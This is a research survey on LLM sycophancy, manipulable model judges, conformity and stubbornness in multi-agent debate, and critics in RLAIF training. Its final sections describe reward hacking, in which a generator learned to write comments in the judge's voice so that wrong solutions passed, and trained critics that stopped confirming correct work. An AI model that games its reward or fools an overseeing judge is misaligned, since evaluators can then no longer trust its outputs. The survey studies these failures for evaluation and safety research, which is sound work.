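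Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 tests on eleven models, comparing each challenged conversation with the same conversation without the challenge. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without redoing anything. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would count both behaviours as sycophancy.

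*Not One Belief* (2026) reported a less favourable result than Sonnet's. Challenges without content led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* offers a possible explanation: such a challenge can lead a model to correct itself if the model can reason before answering again. A test that allows only a one-word verdict may therefore make a judge look worse than it would be in use.

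How far a model moves also depends on the kind of challenge. On 240 moral questions, Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how far they moved when the user stated the opposite opinion, and again by how far they moved when the user disputed the answer without proposing another. The two rankings were almost unrelated. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points in response to a stated opinion and 5 in response to a mild dispute, while Haiku moved 13 and 22 points respectively. Pressure also moved models much more on questions they had answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were likewise easier to mislead when they were unsure.

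### Reversing a verdict and steering it

Developers also use language models to judge other models' work, often by choosing the better of two responses. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested whether challenging a judge's verdict could change it. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each compared 100 pairs of responses. The researchers then asked them to judge again under several conditions. Some challenges only expressed doubt, while others appealed to expert opinion or gave reasons for preferring one response.

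| What followed the first verdict | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| The same question again | 1.0% |
| A neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| A challenge that always favoured the other response | 49% |
| A challenge that favoured a response chosen independently of the verdict | 19.4% |

The 49% measures reversibility, which is how easily a challenge can overturn a verdict. It doesn't show that the challenger can make the judge choose a particular response. If the challenger always opposes the first verdict and there are only two responses, every change of verdict is also a move toward the challenger's side. Such changes could come from a judge that follows the challenger's preference or from one that abandons its verdict whenever anybody questions it.

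Measuring steering requires some challenges that support the first verdict. Let *o* be the chance that the judge changes its verdict when the challenger opposes it, and *s* the chance that it does so when the challenger supports it. If each kind of challenge occurs half the time, then

share of verdicts changed = (*o* + *s*)/2

net movement toward the favoured response = (*o* − *s*)/2.

A judge that follows the challenger might have *o* = 0.49 and *s* = 0. It would change 24.5% of its verdicts, all toward the favoured response, for a net movement of 24.5 percentage points. A judge that is equally likely to switch after any challenge might have *o* = *s* = 0.49. It would change 49% of its verdicts but show no net movement, because it would switch away from the favoured response as often as toward it. Both judges would score 49% in the design with constant opposition.

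No verdict changed after the neutral request, so being asked to think again cannot explain the changes that followed a challenge. That request also provides the baseline for measuring steering. The judges chose the response the challenger would favour in 51.3% of cases after the neutral request and 49.4% after the challenge. Dutta and Moharir report the difference as −0.018, about two percentage points away from the challenger's side, which could easily be chance. Without the baseline, an experimenter might have counted all of the 49.4% as the challenger's success.

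These totals and the formulas above imply that the judges changed about 18% of the verdicts the challenger opposed and 21% of those it supported. The judges may have taken any challenge as a sign of error, paying little attention to which response it favoured.

But the 18% is hard to reconcile with the 49% from the first design, which also measures how often judges give way to opposition. If opposition had been as effective in the second design, at least 24% of all verdicts would have changed, even if supportive challenges had changed none. The challenges in the second design must have been weaker in practice, so its result does not rule out that the stronger challenges in the first can steer judges.

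Steering does occur in other settings. *SWAY* (2026) compared nudges toward a position with nudges away from it, using six models and questions about morals, preferences and open debates. The models mostly agreed more with a position when nudged toward it.

The judges' stability without a challenge also depends on what the experimenter varies. Dutta and Moharir used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's replies, so near-perfect repetition is unsurprising. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, instead swapped the order of the two responses. On difficult comparisons, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases.

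Reversibility and steering don't measure whether a judge's new verdict is better than its first. Dutta and Moharir could compare verdicts with human preferences for 86 of their pairs. When the challenger always opposed the first verdict, the judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with people and 45% of those that agreed. If the human preferences were right, the judges accepted correct challenges only nine percentage points more often than incorrect ones. Because 68% of the first verdicts agreed with people, 64% of the reversals moved away from the human preference. Appeals to authority reduced agreement with people the most, from 67% to 48%.

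### A truthful opponent

A judge may handle the same argument better when it isn't replying to a user. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected pairs of conflicting answers from different models, chosen so that the model under test was right about half the time. The model accepted the rival answer more often when a user raised it in conversation than when the model compared both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning from the user made models more likely to give way, even when its conclusion was wrong.

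In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy explained the right answer neutrally, while the other defended a wrong answer as forcefully as it could. Neither could reply to the other. A third copy chose between the two answers and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

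The simplest measure is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the falsehood. The researchers also weighted verdicts by confidence:

weighted rate = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *c*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the judge chose the falsehood on question *i* and 0 if it chose the truth, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is its confidence. They calculated *c*<sub>*i*</sub> by dividing the judge's rating by five and multiplying the result by the higher of the two probabilities the model assigned to the answers. In their example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

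If a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 when wrong and 0.5 when right, its confidence-weighted error rate is 2.7/6.2, or 44%, compared with an unweighted rate of 30%. A judge that made the same three errors but was equally confident in every verdict would score 30% on both measures, whether it was certain each time or guessing. The weighted rate therefore shows whether a judge is more confident in its errors than in its other verdicts. Agarwal and Khanna present it as a measure of the errors' severity, but it does not show how confident the judge was in absolute terms.

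The researchers tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and limited arguments to between 30 and 300 words. The weighted rate was generally lowest at 90 to 120 words. The researchers suggest that shorter arguments omitted facts the judge needed and longer ones left more room for rhetoric. Most of the models also had higher weighted rates on questions that were not designed to be tricky. The largest model, Phi-4 14B, often remained confident when it was wrong.

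The forceful advocate was always wrong, so these results can't separate the effect of rhetoric from the judge's ability to identify the correct answer. A judge that always ruled against the forceful advocate would have scored perfectly, even if it couldn't answer any of the questions itself. The detective experiment avoided this problem by assigning the manipulative style to each side equally often.

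### Stronger and weaker lawyers

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* did balance its advocates in this way. It used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty language-model judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases after reading one argument for each side. The two arguments came from different advocates, assigned to sides at random.

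A judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates is |*m*₁ − *m*₂|/2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, the score is 0.25. Since each advocate argues both stronger and weaker sides, the merits of the cases should roughly cancel out. An indifferent judge would still score about 0.04 on average over 100 trials, because any chance lead counts as persuasion.

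Averaged over all pairs, the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. For each judge's most unequal pair, the range was 63% to 91%. The researchers also reversed the order of the arguments and ran a one-sided version. In that version, a judge first decided the case without any arguments and then read an argument for the opposite result. The table gives the results for four judges.

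| Judge | More successful advocate wins (average) | Verdict changes if the order is reversed | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument | Same, when the judge also sees its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

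Most one-sided arguments persuaded GPT-5 nano, and its verdict in a two-sided case usually depended on the order of the arguments. This suggests that it seemed the hardest judge to persuade when it heard both sides because it could not tell which argument was better. GPT-5.1 had a similar score with two advocates but also resisted one-sided arguments, which suggests that it relied more on its own view of the case.

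Claude Sonnet's results support Kim and Khashabi's finding about conversation. The model changed its verdict 11% of the time when it simply read the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to its first verdict. Hearing two advocates removes the pressure to agree with a single user.

A judge that favours the better advocate may be right to do so, because that advocate may have found better arguments. To test this, the researchers had copies of the same model argue against each other, giving only one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but the differences were small. Legal content therefore had some influence, but it doesn't explain most of the gap between strong and weak advocates.

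### Training a model to resist

Developers could try to protect a judge by training it to hold its position. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal compared this approach with two others in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. Each reply earned a point for giving the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then trained these two models and a much larger one to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

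One version of the training used only examples in which a model should have resisted persuasion, another used only examples in which it should have accepted a correction, and a third used equal numbers of both. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the first column of results, lower is better.

| Training | Adopted misinformation (70B) | Kept a right answer (8B) | Accepted a correction (8B) | Kept a right answer (70B) | Accepted a correction (70B) |
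|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

A test with only wrong challengers would favour the model trained only to resist, because it adopted misinformation least often. When half of the challengers were right, the same training produced the worst large model, which responded correctly in 32.2% of cases, compared with 58.0% for the untrained model and 74.6% for the balanced one. A test of a judge therefore needs both right and wrong challengers.

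Measuring only the loss of accuracy under pressure can be just as misleading. When a user expressed doubt, the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The model trained only to resist lost 0.4 points, but it was right only 43.9% of the time before the challenge, because some training runs had taught it to refuse to answer. The balanced model was right about 73% of the time both before and after.

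More recent work suggests why it is hard to train models to resist pressure without also affecting how they respond to evidence. Ma and colleagues found that yielding to unsupported pressure and updating on evidence rely on overlapping parts of a model's network. Shapira and colleagues tried simple measures against sycophancy, such as instructions not to defer to the user, and found that the two behaviors also tended to rise and fall together.

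The balanced training seems to have worked by teaching models to compare the two answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict whether the 8B model would switch with about 96% accuracy from just the probabilities it assigned to its current answer and to the alternative. The challenger's apparent confidence made no significant difference. This is a sensible policy as long as the model assigns a higher probability to the truth than to the falsehood. If it has learned a common misconception, it will resist a correct challenger and may give in to an incorrect one.

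## Stubborn members in groups of language models

Unlike the debates described so far, many systems that combine several language models have no separate judge. Each model answers a question alone, reads the other models' answers and reasoning, and then updates its answer. After a few rounds, the models vote. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, but it works more like a committee meeting, because every model defends its own answer and judges the others'. Carro's panels also discussed their verdicts, but only after hearing a debate between outside advocates.

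A group of language models can miss a right answer if one member gives in too easily, and can fail to agree on one if a member never gives in.

### From troublemaker to peacemaker

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied how agreeable the group members were by writing instructions for eight levels. At level 1, the "troublemaker" must put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing. At level 8, the "peacemaker" must please the other members, even at the expense of accuracy. The researchers formed groups of two or three from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and had them discuss each question for five rounds. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and about 1,200 from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning.

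Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers only questions on which the members initially disagree and at least one of them is right. If there are *n* such questions, and the group ends up unanimously wrong on *w* of them and still divided on *d*, then

collapse rate = (*w* + *d*)/*n*.

Suppose two members start out divided on 20 questions, with one of them right each time. They end up agreeing on the right answer to 8 questions and on a wrong answer to 7, and remain divided on 5. Their collapse rate is (7 + 5)/20, or 60%. A second pair also agrees on the right answer to 8 questions, but neither member changes its answer on the other 12. Its rate is also 60%, although neither member has given up a right answer. A high rate can therefore come from members that are too agreeable or too stubborn.

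Pairs given no special instructions had collapse rates of 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro and 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA. Two members who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would have a rate of 50%. When the researchers added a Qwen judge to choose between the two answers, the rate on CommonsenseQA fell to between 36% and 41%, slightly better than a coin toss.

Discussion did little to improve the pairs' accuracy. Two copies of Qwen scored 66.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5% for one copy, and did slightly worse than one copy on CommonsenseQA. Three copies reached 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, but a vote among three models can raise accuracy without discussion. Yao and colleagues did not separate the two effects, because they compared their groups only with single models.

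They then tried every combination of levels. The table shows the results for two kinds of pair on CommonsenseQA.

| Pair | No instruction | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

The worst groups usually consisted of very agreeable members, and among pairs of Qwens, two peacemakers did worst. Yao and colleagues concluded that the best groups mix troublemakers with peacemakers, because some members then keep disagreeing while others can be persuaded. A group of one Llama and two Qwens did best on CommonsenseQA when it mixed the two.

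The evidence against groups of peacemakers is stronger than the evidence for mixing. The best pair of Qwens answered only three more questions correctly than the pair with no instructions, and it was the best of 45 combinations, so its lead could easily be luck. The pair of Qwen and Llama is a counterexample to mixing, because it did best with two troublemakers.

The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate how far each member echoed the others. Members with higher ratings abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation comes from the rating instructions, which define sycophancy partly as switching to match others without independent reasoning.

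The troublemaker chooses its own answer, so despite its name it isn't an assigned advocate. Its instructions forbid it to change its views just to please others, but it should accept a good argument from another member. Yao's experiment is therefore about how firmly members hold their own views, and gives little evidence of what happens when one of them can't change its answer. The "devil" agent in *RedDebate* (2025) is closer to a fixed dissenter because it must reject its targets' answers whether or not they are correct, and keep objecting even when they improve.

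### Members who give way and members who don't

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models gave way too readily. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models by current standards. Unlike Yao, they compared the majority vote before and after discussion, which separated the benefit of voting from any benefit of discussion.

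After two rounds of discussion, all ten groups were less accurate on CommonsenseQA. Seven were less accurate on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and four on school mathematics problems. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but some were large. A group with one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the models, changed by less than a point on each test.

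Members switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not make them keep right answers more often.

A year later, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reported nearly the opposite. The members were Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Thinking Machines' Inkling and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In groups of two or three, they discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. At each turn, a member received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position, or neither.

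Members reported strong agreement with one another's arguments in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10% to 19% under hostile ones, depending on the group. But they rarely changed their answers, finishing with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

Qian also tested mandatory opposition in pairs of models from different developers. One member received a private instruction to argue against the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member, which did not know about the instruction, then replied.

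| Challenger | Challenger's replies that disagreed | Recipient strongly agreed | Recipient changed its option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to agree | about 26% | 50.0% | 6.4% |
| Told to oppose | 100% | 6.3% | 7.7% |

Challengers told to object raised nearly four times as many objections as those free to agree, but answers changed hardly any more often. A model that is free to agree presumably objects when it has found something to object to, so its objections may be better than those it makes when told to object. This resembles Nemeth's result, but her dissenters followed a script, whereas Qian's challengers wrote different arguments in the two conditions.

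The forced objections did have some effect on Qwen. Qian had it rate its earlier position statement on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant complete agreement. It gave 5.5 after reading a forced objection and 6.8 after neutral filler of about the same length. Qwen apparently agreed less with its reasons but kept its conclusion. Inkling's ratings barely changed.

### Changes without any peers

A member that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it without one. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the researchers selected 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered these questions again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing the other copies' answers and reasoning.

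Because every condition started from the same first answer, the researchers could sort all 5,200 answers by what it took to change them.

| What changed the answer | Answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone was enough | 1,923 (37%) | 727 | 452 |
| Seeing the peers' answers, but not reconsidering alone | 960 (18%) | 349 | 295 |
| Seeing the peers' reasoning, but neither of the above | 487 (9%) | 146 | 166 |
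| Other changes | 143 (3%) | – | – |
| Nothing | 1,687 (32%) | – | – |

The remaining changes in the first three rows were from one wrong answer to another. Members changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing their peers' answers. Without the solitary condition, researchers might have attributed all of these changes to conformity, but in 55% of these cases the same member also changed its answer when reconsidering alone.

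Peers still influenced members. Of the 3,277 answers that members kept after reconsidering alone, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the member saw what the others had chosen. Some of these changes were probably noise too, since an answer kept after one reconsideration might not have been kept after another.

These exchanges made the group no more accurate than having its members reconsider alone. Majority-vote accuracy over all 4,900 questions was 76.2% at first and 77.35% after either solitary reconsideration or full discussion, but discussion used 57% more tokens. Compared with solitary reconsideration, discussion corrected the majority's answer to 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reported a worse result for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 66.7% on hard MMLU questions after correcting itself in isolation and 60.7% after discussion.

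Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used a similar control with three small open models and also looked at when members changed their minds. They interrupted members that were about to change their answers and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In discussions, 49% to 65% of the changes were already settled at that point, compared with 13% to 35% when members reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning members wrote after reading their peers therefore seems to have justified a choice they had already made.

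Discussion in these groups raised accuracy over the initial majority vote by at most about one percentage point. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than after members reconsidered alone. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct when members have read one another's answers.

### Explaining the difference

Much of the apparent conflict between Wynn and Qian comes from what they counted. Qian's figure of more than 92% covers all discussions, including many between members who already agreed and had no reason to switch. When Hao's groups were divided on a question, seeing their peers' answers led members to change 47% of their own. If members of unanimous groups had all kept their answers, these changes would amount to about 10% of all 24,500 initial answers, and GPT-4o would have kept its answer about 90% of the time, close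 to Qian's result.

Qian's own data support this explanation. Members of pairs changed their option in only 4% to 5% of all turns. After a reply that leaned toward disagreement, the rate, calculated from the reported counts, was roughly 22% in pairs of GPT-5.6 models and 11% in pairs of models from different developers. Members therefore sometimes changed their option after such a reply, but usually kept it.

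The choice of model also matters. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models discussed moral questions in groups of four. When all three peers opposed them, the more capable models gave in 41.5% of the time and the less capable ones 91.5%. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found that the members' reasoning ability and the group's diversity mattered most for success on logic puzzles. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found that even frontier models still conform to a manufactured consensus.

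The lack of a right answer to converge on probably doesn't fully explain why Qian's members kept their answers to opinion questions, since even the capable models in *Beyond Sycophancy* often gave in on moral questions. The purpose of the discussion may matter more. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer stubborn moves than other models in a game that rewarded agreement. In Qian's discussions, which did not reward agreement, the same model ended with a different option in only 5.5% of comparisons in groups of two and 1.5% in groups of three.

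The wording of the request probably contributed too. Wynn prompted members to use the others' reasoning as advice and give "an updated answer", which could suggest that the first one needed changing. Hao and colleagues tested wording on another set of questions, with no peers involved. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider.

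Nobody has run Qian's models with Wynn's questions and prompts, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. But the two studies counted such different things that they don't show that models have gone from too yielding to too stubborn.

### A holdout among fixed jurors

In the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, one juror in a murder trial votes not guilty and gradually persuades the other eleven. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the jury with twelve copies of a language model. Each copy received the evidence and a description of one juror's personality, arguments and initial vote. The jurors voted after every twelve turns, and a trial ended when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change.

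Ersoz ran the trial three times under each of three conditions with each of two models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-4-Scout. The jury failed to agree in 17 of the 18 trials.

| Condition | Vote changes per trial, GPT-4o | Vote changes per trial, Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned initial votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Assigned votes and an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

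A Llama jury with no assigned votes reached the only verdict, an acquittal. In every trial the holdout raised reasonable doubts, as in the film, but the others seldom changed their votes in response.

Ersoz suggests that heavier training on human feedback made GPT-4o more rigid. Comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't establish this, particularly with three trials per condition. Sharma's evidence that human feedback rewards agreement also suggests the opposite.

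A simpler explanation is that the other eleven jurors were playing parts as well. Juror 3's description, for example, still made him a bully who was "absolutely certain the boy is guilty" after Ersoz removed the assigned votes. A model that plays this character faithfully should be hard to persuade. The descriptions of some jurors who initially voted guilty also included arguments that help clear the defendant in the film, such as the point that an experienced knife fighter would have stabbed upward. The jurors had these arguments from the start but mostly kept their votes.

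The trial therefore placed one stubborn agent among eleven others whose positions were also partly fixed. A holdout can test how members weigh evidence only if those members can change their minds. The verdicts also did not reflect some of the changes in votes. All three Llama juries given the open-minded instruction failed to agree, even though they averaged six vote changes.

### What one fixed dissenter can diagnose

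A dissenter that never changes its answer also distorts any measure that includes that answer. If it always defends a wrong answer, the group can never be unanimously right, and Yao's collapse rate will be 100% whatever the other members do. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found a similar effect in larger populations of models. When 10% of the members were stubborn, the share of Llama populations that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0%. But across the models tested, the average final position changed very little, so the stubborn members blocked agreement without persuading the others.

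Experimenters can avoid this problem by scoring only the members that are free to change. They also need the usual balance of right and wrong positions, and a baseline in which the same members reconsider alone. Suppose that members who start with a different answer adopt the dissenter's 30% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, and that in the baseline they move to those same answers 18% and 8% of the time. The dissenter added 12 percentage points in both cases, so the members were equally susceptible to it whether it was right or wrong. The 10-point gap that seemed to show them responding to the truth of the dissenter's answer came entirely from their own reconsideration.

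Researchers can also use correct dissenters to test how many correct peers a model needs before it answers correctly. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o the answers of four constructed peers and varied how many were right. Its accuracy was 5.6% with none right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer helped, but most of the gain came from adding a second, which made the two sides equal in number.

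A dissenter's effect may depend on whether it gives reasons. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a single correct ally cut people's agreement with a wrong majority from about 32% to 5.5%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open models against a wrong majority that shared the model's group label, such as "Group Blue". An ally from that group who gave the right answer barely changed conformity (16.7% without the ally, 16.4% with it), while an ally labelled as from the other group raised it to 21.4%.

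*Not Just RLHF* (2026) found a much larger benefit from a dissenter that argued for the right answer. On 50 questions, a model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.18 when three peers opposed that answer and 0.84 when one of the three argued for it instead. The two experiments used different models and majorities of different sizes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of argument. An experimenter who uses a dissenter should at least vary its reasons and its label separately from its answer.

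Even a well-designed test of this kind cannot show whether a member that switches its answer has been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that gave in to a majority and found that they still represented the premise behind their original answer. The test also cannot show whether resistance would improve the group. Hao and colleagues instructed the members most likely to adopt a peer's answer to think independently. These members then adopted fewer wrong answers from their peers but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy did not detectably change.

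## Training with a critic that always objects

Most of the advocates described so far did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Training is a harder test of a judge, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

The kinds of wrong answer that a judge tends to accept may be too rare to show up in a one-off test. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong solutions written in a certain way but only 10% of other wrong solutions, and an untrained model writes that way once in 1,000 solutions. A test with 500 solutions has a 61% chance of containing none written that way. During training, each such solution that earns a reward makes the model more likely to write another, so a rare fault can become common. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge's accuracy in one-off tests poorly predicted whether a model would exploit it during training.

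### A critic paid for rejections

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the rewards. The model in training was in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. Both are well behind current models. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

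The larger model played two roles. As the generator, it wrote a solution. As the critic, it read a solution and wrote a short comment, always objecting to it. The judge then decided whether the generator's final answer was right. Unlike a debater assigned a side, the generator chose its own answer.

For each solution, the judge voted eight times. If *r* is the share of votes for the generator, then

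generator's reward = *r*

critic's reward = 1 − *r*.

If the generator wins six of the eight votes, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25, whether or not the solution is right. In this training, the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained some generators without a critic and another with rewards for matching the known answer. This last generator roughly shows what a perfect judge could achieve. After training, a developer would discard the critic and use only the generator's solutions.

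### How to recognise reward hacking

A generator's reward can rise because its solutions improve or because it gets better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. Let *TP* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the right ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *TN* the wrong ones it rejects. Then

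MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The formula is closely related to truth-tracking. If *q* is the share of solutions that are right and *p* the share that the judge accepts, it can be rewritten as

MCC = (*a* − *b*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))).

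In the invented example below, the generator answers 750 of 1,000 problems correctly both before and after it learns to be more convincing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (of 750) | 675 | 735 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (of 250) | 100 | 200 |
| Generator's average reward | 0.775 | 0.935 |
| Judge's accuracy | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The reward rises although the solutions are no better. The judge's accuracy falls by only four points, because most solutions are right and the judge now accepts more of the right ones as well as more of the wrong ones. The MCC falls much further because the judge has become worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

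Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training. This definition is slightly too broad, because the MCC could fall without any exploitation if the generator stops making obvious mistakes and leaves the judge with only subtle ones. A falling MCC is stronger evidence of reward hacking when reward is also rising and accuracy is falling.

### What the critic changed

All three signs appeared when the generator trained without a critic. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining.

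| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verified answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Compared with training with this judge alone, adding the critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, and using verified answers raised it by 4.7. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap.

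That percentage is imprecise because it divides one small difference by another and relies on a single run with verified answers. The researchers put the probability that the critic gave the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the right answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so would not know when to stop training. But the runs with a critic learned more slowly, because the learning rate had been cut to a quarter to keep the two roles stable and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Some of the delay in reward hacking may therefore come from slower training. A run without a critic at the same slow rate would help separate the critic's effect from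 the effect of slower training.

The solutions are better evidence that the critic made a difference. Without a critic, the generator increasingly wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Over the same training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

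In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain. It assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it already or may type it at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which brings the total to 704. The generator repeatedly declared its reasoning sound, partly in the critic's voice. The judge retraced the argument and accepted it.

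The generators trained with a critic did not develop this habit, though they still took unjustified shortcuts. One claimed that an expression reached its minimum at a value the variables could not produce. The critic explained the error in a few sentences, and the judge rejected the solution.

Two remedies that required fewer resources failed. Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose the better of two solutions, but the generator learned to exploit this judge even faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall faster than in the ordinary runs without a critic.

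### An honest instruction with an adversarial reward

Kenton and colleagues gave the critic one of two instructions. By default, they told it to be an "Honest Broker" and either explain an error that changed the answer or confirm that the solution was right. In the alternative, they told it to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If it could find no error, it should direct the judge to the part that most needed checking rather than endorse the solution.

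Critics given either instruction ended up behaving the same way. They often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. They pointed out steps the generator had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

The reward explains why, since a critic that truthfully confirms a right solution makes the judge more likely to accept it and so gets a lower reward. Only one of the four runs used the alternative instruction, so this comparison could miss some differences. Still, it suggests that the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study, which could agree and seldom invented faults, might not stay that way if developers trained them with this reward.

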